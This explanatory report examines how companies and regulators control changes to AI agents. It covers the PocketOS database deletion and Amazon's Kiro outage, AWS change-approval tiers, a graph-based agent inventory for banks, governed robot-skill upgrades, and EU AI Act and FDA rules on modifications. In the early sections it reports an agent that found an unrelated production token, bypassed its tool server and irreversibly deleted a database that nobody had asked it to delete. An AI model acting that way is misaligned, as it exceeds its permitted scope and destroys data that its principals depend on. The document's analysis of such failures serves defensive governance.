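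| Deletion | It took effect at once | A 48-hour delay | Only in the dashboard |
| Backup | PocketOS's backups depended on the deleted volume | A copy under separate control | Yes |

Crane does not say whether PocketOS had set Cursor to ask for approval before running commands. Either the approval step failed or the company had not used a control it already had. Even a working approval prompt might not have helped much, because few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command.

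A narrower token would have helped, but perhaps less than Abdelwahab implies. Railway's *Public API* documentation says that a project token works in only one environment, so a token for staging could not have accessed the production database. But if PocketOS needed to manage the domains of its live service, it needed a token for production, and Railway's tokens are not limited to one kind of operation. In August 2026, a reply to dimau's *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* confirmed that Railway still had no read-only tokens. A token for production domains might therefore still have been able to delete the volume.

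Delayed deletion is the more robust control because it works even if every earlier one fails, and nobody has to foresee how the mistake will happen. Railway already kept volumes for 48 hours after a customer deleted them in the dashboard. After the incident, it extended the delay to the API call that the agent had used. The delay helps only if someone notices the loss in time, which is almost certain for a database that a business uses every day but much less certain for an archive that people open once a year.

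A control also has to cover every route to the same harm. Abdelwahab wrote in April that all deletions now had the delay. In June, whoszsubham (2026) reported in *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres* that they had deleted a live project from the command line. Railway's support replied that such deletions were still immediate and permanent. The support team may have been relying on old guidance, or Railway may have changed only the call that deletes a single volume and not the one that deletes a whole project. A reply to sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* describes the fix as a change to the single-volume call.

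The new delay caused some confusion. In August, meirelon complained in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that the API reported success but the volume was still there. Railway had queued the volume for deletion, but the API's reply had not changed to reflect the delay, so the customer kept repeating the deletion. An agent could easily do the same, or try something more drastic. Holding the data cost very little, since meirelon put the price of the volume at about two cents a month.

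An agent with legitimate access to a database can erase its records despite the delay and a narrow token, so customers also need a backup the agent cannot reach. Railway's *Backups* page still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and Railway's guide for Postgres databases describes exported copies as the layer that customers control entirely. If PocketOS had exported its database every night to another company's storage, it would have lost at most a day of bookings, even without Railway's help.

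### Why an instruction is weaker than an enforced limit

Crane concludes that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." The model can act against an instruction in its prompt, but a limit in the token or the API applies whatever the model chooses to do.

An instruction also covers only what its author thought of, as the rule about git commands shows. A broader rule, such as "never delete anything without asking", would cover more cases but would still fail some of the time. Suppose an agent follows it in 99.9% of the situations where it matters. Over 1,000 such situations, the chance of at least one violation is:

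1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

This assumes that violations are independent, and nobody has measured the violation rate for Cursor. But a very reliable instruction can still be inadequate when one failure destroys a database. Warnings in documentation have the same weakness. Before the incident, Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* stated that the call would permanently delete the volume and all its data, but that warning could not stop an agent that had not read the page.

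Enforced limits also hold when the agent changes. A team has to test an instruction again with every new model, but a token without delete permission can't be used to delete anything, whichever model uses it. Instructions are still useful for things a server cannot check, such as which of two harmless approaches a team prefers.

The limits have to be in the right place, however. An agent whose tool server offers only predefined tools can still call a permitted tool on the wrong target. If it finds a powerful token on disk, it can also bypass the tool server and contact the API directly, as the agent at PocketOS did. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in writing that, because Railway's own tool server offers agents only predefined tools, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue."

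### Amazon's outages and the dispute over their cause

People can also set enforced limits wrongly. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report on a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. According to the report, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes without oversight, Kiro deleted and recreated a system, and the outage lasted 13 hours. Kiro reportedly had a human operator's permissions, and AWS did not require a second person to review its changes.

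Amazon rejects this explanation. It says that "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" caused what it calls a brief interruption, and that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. The problem affected one service, which helps customers track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon also says that the newspaper's claim of a second event affecting AWS is entirely false. It nevertheless made peer review mandatory for production access.

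In both versions, the main weakness was that the engineer's role had too much access, Kiro could use that access, and no one reviewed the agent's changes before they reached the live system. A narrower role or review by a second person could have prevented the outage. Unlike PocketOS, AWS appears to have lost the use of a service but not its data.

A second dispute, in March 2026, concerned Amazon's retail website. The Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* described a briefing note from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, which required senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the newspaper as reporting that, before the meeting, Amazon deleted a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. Amazon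 says that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool, that none involved AI-written code, and that it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers who use AI. Amazon has not published the documents or its full incident reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether AI-assisted changes caused a pattern of outages or whether Amazon tightened its review of them.

Amazon connects only one incident to an AI tool, and it happened differently from the deletion at PocketOS. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Having a person between the tool and the website was not enough to prevent the fault. Current documentation might have prevented it, as might a reviewer who checked the advice against another source. Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI" and says its systems let a user error have a broader impact than it should have.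 On that view, the missing control was a limit on how much of the site one change could affect.

### Were these ordinary access-control failures?

Much of this resembles incidents without AI. The user antjanlaban, whose request to Railway mentions no agent, had two volumes attached to one database and deleted the wrong one. Another user, whoszsubham, was trying to delete empty duplicate projects and reported that the command-line tool unexpectedly deleted the live one as well. antjanlaban seems not to have hesitated long enough to catch the mistake, although Railway (2026) argues in its release notes that a human hesitates before a bad command while an agent calls the next tool.

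The companies also have reasons to prefer particular explanations. Railway can blame the agent, Crane can blame his suppliers, and Amazon has been promoting Kiro. Gizmodo accepts Amazon's argument that a person could have made the same error as Kiro, but points out that an agent made this one.

The weak permission alone does not explain the loss at PocketOS, because the agent also contributed. antjanlaban and whoszsubham had each decided to delete something and lost the wrong data, but by Crane's account nobody at PocketOS had asked for a deletion. The agent also used a dormant permission. PocketOS's staff knew the token as a way to manage domains, and its other permissions did no harm while only they used it. An agent looking for a credential that works may not know, or take into account, what the credential was meant for. The PocketOS agent also acted too quickly for anyone to step in.

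These cases do not show that agents cause more accidents than people doing the same work. Another Railway customer reported a similar loss two weeks before PocketOS (thwu1, 2026, *My claude code deleted the whole project, is it possible to recover*), but a few forum posts cannot establish a rate. Amazon says it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but it has provided no data that would let others check, according to *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*.

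The access-control explanation is right about the main remedy, because neither a careless person nor a careless agent can delete data with a credential that doesn't allow deletion. But controls designed for employees may not be enough for agents. Before a company lets an agent work on a developer's computer, it should search that computer for forgotten credentials, because the agent may find them.

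## Who approves a change: Amazon Web Services' guidance and a graph-based proposal

After the December 2025 outage, AWS required a second person to review changes to its live systems. Applying this rule to every change to a company's agents would soon cause approval fatigue. AWS's guidance for customers who build agents therefore reserves human review for riskier changes. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a stricter scheme for banks that also accounts for how agents depend on one another.

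The difference matters most when a provider releases a new version of a model. Suppose the travel company runs all its agents on the old version.

### The AWS tiers

AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP03 Augment change management to accommodate technical improvements and business requirements* sorts changes by technical scope and business impact. Technical scope is whether the change affects a prompt, a tool, the model or the architecture. Business impact can be none, a minor adjustment, a significant change to a process, or an effect on compliance, such as a new legal duty. Together, these determine who must approve the change and how much documentation and testing it needs.

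Each company has to fill in this matrix for itself, but AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* offers a simpler list (SME means subject-matter expert):

| Tier | Changes | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low risk | Minor prompt wording, logging settings | Automated tests |
| 2, medium risk | New tool integrations, restructured prompts, model parameters | Automated tests and peer review |
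| 3, high risk | New model, more autonomy, new categories of tool, changes to guardrails | Automated tests and approval by several people, including the technical lead and the business owner |

The travel company's new model falls into Tier 3. The automated tests run first, so reviewers don't spend time on a model that fails them. The technical lead can then judge the results, and the business owner can decide, for example, whether customers will accept an agent that asks more questions before booking.

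If an approver does not respond, the request goes to a substitute. AWS also suggests approving low-risk changes automatically after a timeout. This is unnecessary for Tier 1 changes, which need no human approval, and would let Tier 2 changes through without the required peer review.

AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends recording a number, a description of the change, an author and a link to test results for every version. The team also designates one version as the known-good baseline, which is not always the previous version, since that one may have been live for only an hour and not yet proved stable. A new version starts with 5 to 10% of traffic, and if quality falls below a threshold, an automated rollback should restore the baseline in under five minutes. Teams should rehearse the rollback every quarter. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02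 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment* adds that they should deliberately trigger a rollback while testing the release process.

The five-minute target covers only the restoration. Noticing the problem usually takes much longer. Suppose the travel agent handles 1,000 requests a day, 5% of them with the new model, and the company can tell which bookings succeeded. With the error rates used earlier for AgentAssay, detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 80% takes about 92 requests on the new model, or two days. Detecting a fall from 90% to 87% takes about 890 requests, or 18 days.

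### Where the tiers can fail

The tiers depend on somebody judging a change correctly before testing it. AWS reserves Tier 1 for edits that can't materially alter the agent's behaviour. But the length limits that Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt looked like a minor edit, and they lowered coding quality. AWS's list of common mistakes includes treating prompt changes as low-risk. A cautious company could put every prompt edit in Tier 2 until tests have shown that the edit has no effect.

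The approval process also starts with a change request, and nobody at the travel company files one when the provider changes a model without changing its name. Restoring the baseline would bring back the old prompt and tool permissions. It would bring back the old model only if the baseline specifies an exact version that the provider still offers.

The guidance does cover the problem that an agent can become wrong without changing. If the travel company shortens its refund period, the agent will keep quoting the old one. AWS recommends recording which business processes each agent depends on, notifying the agent's owner when one of them changes, and checking periodically, for example every quarter, that the agent still matches them.

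AWS has a commercial interest in this advice. The guidance refers readers to AWS monitoring and workflow services and credits AWS solutions architects as contributors. Most of the recommendations would work equally well with other software. AWS presents no evidence that companies using these tiers have fewer failures. It does recommend tracking the number of changes and how long approvals take, which would at least show a company whether its process has become too slow.

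### Agents as a graph

Banks keep an inventory of the mathematical models they use, with a risk rating and validation status for each. Narayanan and Nagaraj argue that an inventory updated only periodically cannot keep up with agents, which call one another and run on models that outside providers change. The two propose turning the inventory into a program that controls the agents and blocks any agent without a "validated" status from running.

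The program represents the agents as nodes in a graph. An arrow leads from one agent to another if the second uses the first one's output or calls it as a tool. The graph cannot contain loops, so if agents call each other repeatedly, each pass counts as a separate copy, up to a fixed limit.

Every agent has a risk score:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the greatest harm a wrong output could do, scored from 1 to 10. A is the agent's autonomy, from 1 if a person approves every action to 5 if nobody reviews individual actions. T is the sum of the scores for the agent's tools, capped at 20. A tool scores 0.5 if it only reads internal data, 1 if it reads from an outside service, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes, and 5 if it makes irreversible changes.

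The highest possible score is 38. Agents that score at least 28.5 are in Tier 1, those from 15.2 up to 28.5 are in Tier 2, and the rest are in Tier 3. Tier 1 is for the most dangerous agents, the reverse of AWS's numbering, so the names "high", "middle" and "low" are clearer.

### A small example

Suppose the travel company has split its work among three agents that share one model. A search agent finds flights, a booking agent buys tickets based on the search results, and a report agent summarises the bookings for the accounts department. The company has two tools, one for searching and one for booking.

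| Agent | Tool | Receives input from | I × A | T | Risk score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Flight search (outside, read-only) | None | 3 × 5 | 1 | 9.4 | Low |
| Booking | Ticket purchase (irreversible) | Search | 7 × 5 | 5 | 23.0 | Middle |
| Report | None | Booking | 2 × 4 | 0 | 4.8 | Low |

Suppose the search tool's operator rewords the tool's description and the search agent fails its next behavioural test. Any agent that depends on a failed agent, directly or through others, is blocked. The booking and report agents are therefore blocked too, although both passed their own tests. If the booking agent had failed instead, only the report agent would have been blocked with it.

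An agent's score also rises by 15 for each failed agent upstream and by 5 for each blocked one. This brings the booking agent's score to 38.0 and the report agent's to 24.8. Staff can see from these scores how heavily the failure affects each agent. The program doesn't use them to decide which agents stop, so it doesn't block an agent merely because its work is risky.

Under this scoring, an agent whose every action needs approval always belongs to the low tier, because even with the maximum impact and tool scores it reaches only 14. That gives human approval a lot of credit, given the evidence of approval fatigue. Narayanan and Nagaraj claim to prove that a large number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier. Their proof shows only that tools cannot lift an agent out of the low tier if it scores zero for impact and autonomy. An agent with 24 points from impact and autonomy would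 move from the middle tier to the high tier if it had 23 tools for reading internal data.

The model and the tools appear only as details in each agent's record, not as nodes, so the graph cannot show directly what a change to one of them might affect. If a company added them as nodes, arrows from the model would lead to all three agents. Following the arrows from the search tool would also lead to all three, while following those from the booking tool would lead only to the booking and report agents. The company would then know which agents to retest after each change, even before any had failed.

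### What happens when the model changes

For a new model version, Narayanan and Nagaraj set out a separate procedure:

1. The program immediately suspends every affected agent.
2. It discards the agent's behavioural baseline and the recent records it was comparing with that baseline.
3. The agent goes through full validation with the new model, which also produces a new baseline.
4. The program reinstates the agent only if it passes.

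High-tier and middle-tier agents cannot get a waiver.

To create a baseline for how an agent normally reasons, another model converts the agent's written reasoning from many validation runs into embeddings (lists of numbers), and the program averages them. In everyday use, the program compares the average of recent runs with this baseline. A moderate difference prompts a person to read some of the reasoning, and a large one suspends the agent. A new language model may phrase its reasoning differently even when it reaches the same decisions, so the old baseline could cause false alarms or give false reassurance.

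Validation requires at least 500 runs for a high-tier agent, 200 for a middle-tier one and 50 for a low-tier one. People must also check at least a tenth of the reasoning. For the travel company, that means 300 runs and 30 records of reasoning to read. At Bhardwaj's estimate of $5 to $15 for a complex run, each new model version would cost $1,500 to $4,500 to validate. The company would also need access to the model's reasoning, which Claude Code stopped saving in its local logs in March 2026. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

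Under the AWS tiers, by contrast, the old model would keep serving customers while the company tested the new one, as long as the provider still offered the old one. Suspension makes most sense when the provider has already replaced the model and the company has no validated version left. The program checks for such replacements hourly for high-tier agents, daily for middle-tier ones and weekly for low-tier ones. The search agent could therefore run on an untested model for up to a week while the booking agent bought tickets based on its results. The check would also miss faults in the provider's servers that leave the version number unchanged, such as those that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025.

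The waiver rule has a similar gap. It depends only on an agent's own tier, so the company could waive validation for the search agent even though the booking agent relies on it. If the company suspended the search agent instead, its status would be "pending revalidation", but the booking agent would officially remain validated because the blocking rule covers only agents that depend on a failed or blocked one. The company could easily close both gaps by blocking agents that depend on a pending one and basing waivers on the highest tier among all the agents a change can reach.

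Nobody appears to have tested the scheme on real agents. Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated an inventory of 17 fictional agents without running a language model. They made one agent fail, and the program blocked the six that depended on it and left the other ten running. This confirms that the code follows the blocking rule, but not that the rule blocks the right agents in practice. The researchers also changed the simulated reasoning of seven agents. The monitor flagged all seven and no others, but the changes were large. The simulation did not include a new model version.

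### Upgrades to a simulated robot arm

*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, April 2026) tests a scheme for updating embodied agents, which control a robot or a simulated body. The agent itself stays the same, while developers replace the modules for its skills, such as grasping or placing an object, with newer versions. The old version of a module stays in control while the new one undergoes evaluation.

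| How an upgrade can fail | Check before activation |
|---|---|
| Interface: the rest of the system calls the new version in a way it no longer supports | Compare inputs, outputs and dependencies |
| Policy: the new version does things that the safety rules do not cover | Compare its permissions with the rules |
| Behaviour: it succeeds more often but acts less safely | Compare its success, timing, retries, violations and recoveries with the old version's |
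| Recovery: the system can no longer stop it safely or go back | Confirm that the old version still loads and that the stop and fallback functions work |

The recovery check is the most useful addition to the other two schemes. In one of Qin and colleagues' examples, an upgraded gripper succeeds more often, but it presses 40% harder and skips an alignment check. Every movement stays within the safety limits, but the procedure for undoing a failed grasp relied on that check. The equivalent for a language-model agent is checking before an upgrade whether the provider will still offer the old model if the company needs it later.

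A candidate that passes these checks goes through tests in isolation. It then enters shadow deployment, in which both versions receive the same live input but only the old one controls the arm. After activation, the system keeps monitoring the new version. If its behaviour drifts too far, the system restores the old version. In milder cases, it can send the new version back for more testing or restrict it to safer settings.

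Qin and colleagues compared this process with making no upgrades and with installing every upgrade immediately. They ran each strategy 15 times in a simulator, with six rounds of upgrades. These are the average results after the last round:

| Strategy | Task success | Unsafe activations | Policy violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No upgrades | 65.5% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Immediate upgrades | 72.9% | 60.0% | 28.2% |
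| Governed upgrades | 67.4% | 0% | 9.4% |

The safety benefit was large. The governed runs had no unsafe activations in any round, although with only 15 runs, as many as 18% of runs could still have one in the long term. But immediate upgrades raised task success by 7.4 points and governed upgrades by only 1.9, so governance kept about a quarter of the improvement, although Qin and colleagues claim it kept "most".

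Their other results are mixed. The initial checks rejected 18 of 24 faulty upgrades and accepted all 18 good ones. But the researchers designed the faults themselves, in the same four categories as the checks, so real faults may be harder to detect. Shadow deployment found about 40% of the problems, all of which the isolated tests had missed. Rollback worked in only about 80% of attempts, even in a simulator.

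Another test suggests that the process can be far too strict. It caught every faulty upgrade in three settings, but it also appears to have rejected 54% to 64% of the good ones. The paper labels this figure as the share of faulty upgrades accepted, which cannot be right if the process caught them all. The accompanying text suggests that it is the share of good upgrades rejected.

The framework would not directly cover the travel company's new model, because it is designed for an agent that stays fixed while only its skills change. The company could still follow the framework's steps in the same order. The new model could process the same requests as the old one, using a simulated booking tool instead of the real one, until the company was ready to decide.

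### Revalidation and delay

Strict revalidation takes time that a company may not have. If validation takes five working days and the provider releases four versions a year, a company that suspends its agents each time goes without them for 20 working days a year. Passing validation also doesn't guarantee that an agent can keep running. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused limited internal use of a long-running model after failures its existing evaluations had not captured, and restored limited access after adding new evaluations, monitoring and user controls. A company in that position needs extra time to write new tests because repeating the old ones isn't enough.

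Keeping the old version in service during validation avoids the interruption but can leave a security flaw open. For example, a team that spent a week testing the corrected Git tool server before deploying it would have kept the file-overwriting flaw during that time. Suspending the agent would have prevented it from triggering the flaw, but other programs using the same server would still have been exposed.

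The company can compare the two risks. Suppose that validation takes d days, that each day brings a chance q of an attack through the old flaw, and that the attack would cost L. The update has a chance p of containing a fault that would cost M, and validation would catch a share c of such faults. Waiting is worthwhile if:

c × p × M > d × q × L

With a five-day delay, a daily chance of 0.2% and a possible loss of €500,000, waiting costs €5,000 on average. If 4% of updates contain a fault that costs €50,000, and validation catches three-quarters of them, validation saves €1,500 on average, so the company should install this update first and finish testing afterwards. If such a fault could instead make the agent destroy a database worth €1 million, validation would save €30,000, and waiting would be the better choice. An update that fixes no security flaw can wait in either case, unless the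 delay has other costs. These numbers are rough guesses, but they show why one waiting period for every update is a poor rule.

AWS warns that teams bypass a heavy process when a change is urgent, which leaves no record of what they did. A short official route for security fixes would be safer. One named person could approve the fix after a brief test of the agent's riskiest tasks, and full validation could follow within a few days. If the flaw affects only one tool, the company can often turn off that tool until the fix has passed its tests, instead of releasing the fix before full validation.

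## When a change needs new legal approval: the EU AI Act and the FDA's change plans

Companies decide which changes to most agents need approval, but in a few fields the law sets the rule. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires an assessment before a "high-risk" AI system goes on sale or into use, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale. Both have a test for which later changes require a new approval, and both let the maker describe some changes in advance and then make them without one.

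Suppose a company sells hospitals an agent that sorts referrals. The agent reads a family doctor's letter, looks up the patient's test results with a tool that another company operates, chooses a department and puts the patient in an urgent or a routine queue. The language model comes from an outside provider. Three changes follow:

1. The maker rewrites the system prompt to help the agent recognise urgent cases.
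2. The provider replaces the model with a newer version.
3. The tool's operator changes a default, so that a search with no stated period covers six months of results instead of two years.

### Is the agent high-risk, or a medical device?

An AI system can be high-risk under the AI Act in two main ways. Its use can be listed in Annex III, which includes emergency patient triage but not the sorting of ordinary referrals. It can also be a regulated product, or part of one, if product safety law requires an independent body to assess that product. The referral agent would probably be high-risk in the second way, as a medical device, because it judges urgency from symptoms and test results. EU device rules generally require an independent assessment of software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. An agent that only forwarded each letter to the department named in it would probably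 be an administrative tool and not high-risk in either way.

US law also defines a device by its intended use, such as diagnosing or treating disease. It excludes administrative software and some software whose recommendations a clinician can check independently. The example therefore assumes that the agent puts patients in a queue without a clinician reviewing each case. If a clinician reviewed every suggestion, the agent would less clearly be a device.

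The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment published in July, postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment also lets the European Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection, so the maker cannot yet know exactly which requirements the agent will have to meet.

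### Substantial modification under the AI Act

A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". In Article 3(23), the European Union defines this as a change, made after the system is on the market or in use, that meets two conditions:

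substantial modification = not planned in the initial assessment AND (affects compliance OR changes the intended purpose)

Even a large change is therefore exempt if the provider (the Act's term for the company responsible for the system) planned it in the initial assessment, and an unplanned change is exempt if it affects neither the system's compliance nor its purpose.

The Act sets no threshold for when a change "affects" compliance. If a new prompt raises the agent's accuracy from 90% to 94%, the agent still complies, but it meets the accuracy requirement to a different degree. The Act's explanation, on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, is broader than the article because it covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. A recital helps courts interpret a law but is not itself a rule. If courts read the article this broadly, almost any unplanned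 edit to an agent's prompt could require a new assessment.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), written by the information systems professor Daniel Schnurr for the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues for a narrower reading. Schnurr would require a new assessment if a change adds functions that bring new risks, or if it significantly alters the system's performance, bias or robustness. In his view, revised system prompts and added tools may have such effects. He adds that a new assessment may take less work than it sounds, because the EU's general product guidance does not require a maker to repeat tests on aspects the change did not affect.

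Official guidance could settle some of this. By June 2026 the Commission had published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, but according to CERRE it was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Medical device makers must also apply a separate test for significant changes under device law, and EU guidance already gives worked software examples for that test.

### Changes determined in advance

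Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after it goes on sale do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. The definition in Article 3(23) already exempts planned changes to any system, so the two provisions overlap.

It is unclear how the specific exemption applies to agents. The European Commission's page describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". An agent that saves notes on earlier referrals and uses them later might fit this description, even though its model never changes.

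It is also unclear how precise a plan must be. Model retirements are predictable, so the maker could write that it will replace the model about once a year. But the recital also requires the maker to have assessed the planned changes to a learning system, and nobody can assess a model that does not exist yet. The maker can assess only its procedure for testing the new model in advance.

### When responsibility moves to someone else

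Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes over the provider's duties, including the new assessment. A hospital would become the provider if it rewrote the referral agent's instructions in a way the maker had not planned and this affected compliance. The same happens if someone gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, for example by setting up a general office assistant to sort referrals.

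The original provider must then share information and give reasonable technical access, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Companies that supply tools or components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with its provider on the information and help they will give. But CERRE finds no rule that directly requires someone who modifies a system to tell the original provider.

Article 25 is written for cases where somebody decides to change an AI system's purpose. Schnurr notes that a general-purpose agent with access to an organisation's systems might begin high-risk work by itself, as part of a broader task. For example, an agent asked to clear a hospital's backlog of letters might start ranking patients by urgency. Schnurr thinks the article fits this case poorly and asks for guidance on whether the agent's provider or the organisation using it is responsible.

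### The FDA's change plans

In the United States, a maker normally needs a new FDA submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, report that the current guidance came out in August 2025. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) divides a plan into three parts, which might look like this for the referral agent:

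| Part | What the maker writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes it intends to make | Reword the instructions for recognising urgent referrals |
| Modification protocol | How it will develop, test and release each change, with pass marks set in advance | Test each version on letters that specialists have graded, and release it only if it finds nearly as many urgent cases as the original |
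| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how it will limit the risks | A missed urgent case delays treatment, so a nurse checks a sample of the routine queue |

The earlier edition of the guidance, from December 2024 (FDA, 2024), uses hypothetical devices to show which changes a plan covers. In one example, software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the maker to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as the software still detects nearly as many real emergencies. A retrained version that meets this standard needs no new submission. In a second scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, and the maker wants to advertise this. The plan did not include that claim, so it needs a new submission.

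Departing from the planned testing method can also require a new submission, even when the change itself was in the plan. In another example, a maker retrains ventilator software as planned but needs a new submission because it has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. Selling a device after departing from its plan can be illegal, and changing the plan usually requires a submission too.

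In the alarm example, the maker compares each new version with the original device, not the previous version, which prevents small losses from adding up. Suppose the referral agent's plan allows a loss of two percentage points in the share of urgent cases it finds. If the maker compared each version only with the one before it, five updates could lose ten points. Comparing with the original limits the total loss to two points. Schnurr suggests a similar safeguard for the EU, a periodic review of whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification.

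The FDA also recommends that makers consider negative flips, though it doesn't use that term. It asks whether a maker will run earlier patients' data through the updated model and tell people if the results differ in a clinically meaningful way. For the referral agent, rerunning the data could reveal patients who are still waiting in the routine queue because the old version wrongly put them there.

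### The three changes to the hospital agent

| Change | EU AI Act | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| The maker rewrites the prompt | A new assessment only if the change is unplanned and affects compliance or purpose | No new submission if the change follows the plan; otherwise one is needed if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
| The provider replaces the model | The same test, but it is unclear how specific the plan must be and who is responsible for an unannounced change | The plan might cover a replacement that the maker tests first; an unannounced one is unsettled |
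| The tool's default changes | It is unclear whether this is a change to the agent at all | A plan can cover some changes to inputs, but probably not one that nobody announced |

The prompt is the easiest case because the maker controls both the wording and the release date. The testing could still be expensive. Suppose the original agent finds 95% of urgent referrals, and the maker has to show that the new version is no more than two percentage points worse. Even if the two versions are equally good, a test with 80% power and a one-sided error rate of 2.5% needs about 1,860 urgent referrals for each version. If one letter in ten is urgent, specialists would have to grade about 18,600 letters to find 1,860 urgent ones. Running both versions on the same letters would reduce the number needed.

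If the maker can pin the old model, replacing it resembles a planned update. Schnurr discusses a similar case in which a vendor replaces the model inside a recruitment tool. That change may count as substantial, depending on whether the initial assessment anticipated it. But the maker can use the old model only until the provider retires it. If the new model fails the protocol, or a new approval takes longer than the provider's notice period, the hospital may have to sort referrals by hand in the meantime.

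The rules are harder to apply when a model provider replaces the model without notice. The EU definition refers to a change to the system, regardless of who changes it, so the maker might need a new assessment for a change it did not know about. Alternatively, because Article 25 applies to any third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system, the model provider could arguably become responsible for the agent. That would be surprising for a company that supplies the same model to thousands of customers, and the Act does not clearly settle the question. In the United States, the maker could not do the pre-release testing that its protocol requires, and the FDA treats a failure to follow the plan as a deviation.

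The EU must also decide when a modified general-purpose model counts as a new model, which is separate from whether the agent needs a new assessment. The Commission's research centre, the JRC, describes two ways to measure the change. One compares the original and modified models' capabilities or individual answers, and the other uses indirect measures of how the developer altered the model. Comparing individual answers could reveal negative flips, but the maker would still need to test the agent on referrals.

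The tool's new default could do the most harm with the least warning. A patient with an abnormal result from nine months ago now appears to have none, so the agent may choose the routine queue even though its prompt and model haven't changed. This is arguably a change to the system if the tool is part of the agent, but if the tool is only a source of information, the agent has just received different input.

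CERRE describes the same problem in a chain of hospital systems. One system estimates the risk of surgery, and two others use its estimates, one to advise on anaesthesia and the other to monitor patients on the ward for deterioration. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients and follows a plan declared in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the other two now receive scores outside the range for which their makers tested them, and the ward system may get worse even though it has not changed. If regulators examine each system separately, none may need a new assessment. The referral agent's maker can avoid this fault by stating the search period in every call, as with the "private" setting on GitHub.

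### Can a plan cover changes made by outside suppliers?

Advance plans seem to suit agents because they permit change within fixed limits. They also require the maker to set its pass marks before it sees the results. The FDA's 2024 guidance describes such plans as often the least burdensome way to support repeated improvement while keeping a device safe and effective. Schnurr makes a similar case for the EU, arguing that AI systems need frequent updates and that too broad a definition of substantial modification would discourage companies from improving them. Companies that sell AI have an interest in this position. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series in which his paper appeared, although CERRE says they bear no responsibility for its contents. The argument is still strong for changes the maker controls.

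The main objection is that nobody can list in advance the changes that outside suppliers will make. Zhou (2026) notes in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that a provider's new model can alter regulated software without any visible change to its code, and that this may require a new assessment. RAPS reports that Aldo Badano, who directs an FDA division that studies medical software, listed models from outside the device maker among the challenges of regulating generative AI. An FDA advisory committee warned that makers may struggle to provide evidence about a device's performance when the device uses someone else's model.

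None of them concludes that change plans are useless, and the FDA has not settled the question. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported in August that the agency had published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments. Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, writes in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* that the discussion paper includes a separate question on model updates because the vendor, rather than the device maker, may trigger the change. The discussion paper also suggests retesting a modified device on the capabilities tested before its approval, with a change plan as one way to arrange this.

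One answer to the objection is for the plan to state the conditions a change must meet instead of naming the change. In another of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software that analyses photographs of skin lesions may run on additional smartphones if their cameras meet minimum specifications and the software performs as well as before. The maker does not have to know in advance which phones other companies will release. A plan for the referral agent could similarly allow any later model from the same provider that passes the protocol.

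The comparison with smartphones has two weaknesses. First, a camera's specifications cover much of what matters to the skin software, but no short list of specifications describes how a language model will interpret a referral. The change plan would therefore have to rely mostly on tests, and the FDA might find "any later model" too broad, since it recommends a small number of specific changes. Second, the maker of the skin software decides when to support a new phone, while a model provider or tool operator may make a change without waiting for anyone to test it.

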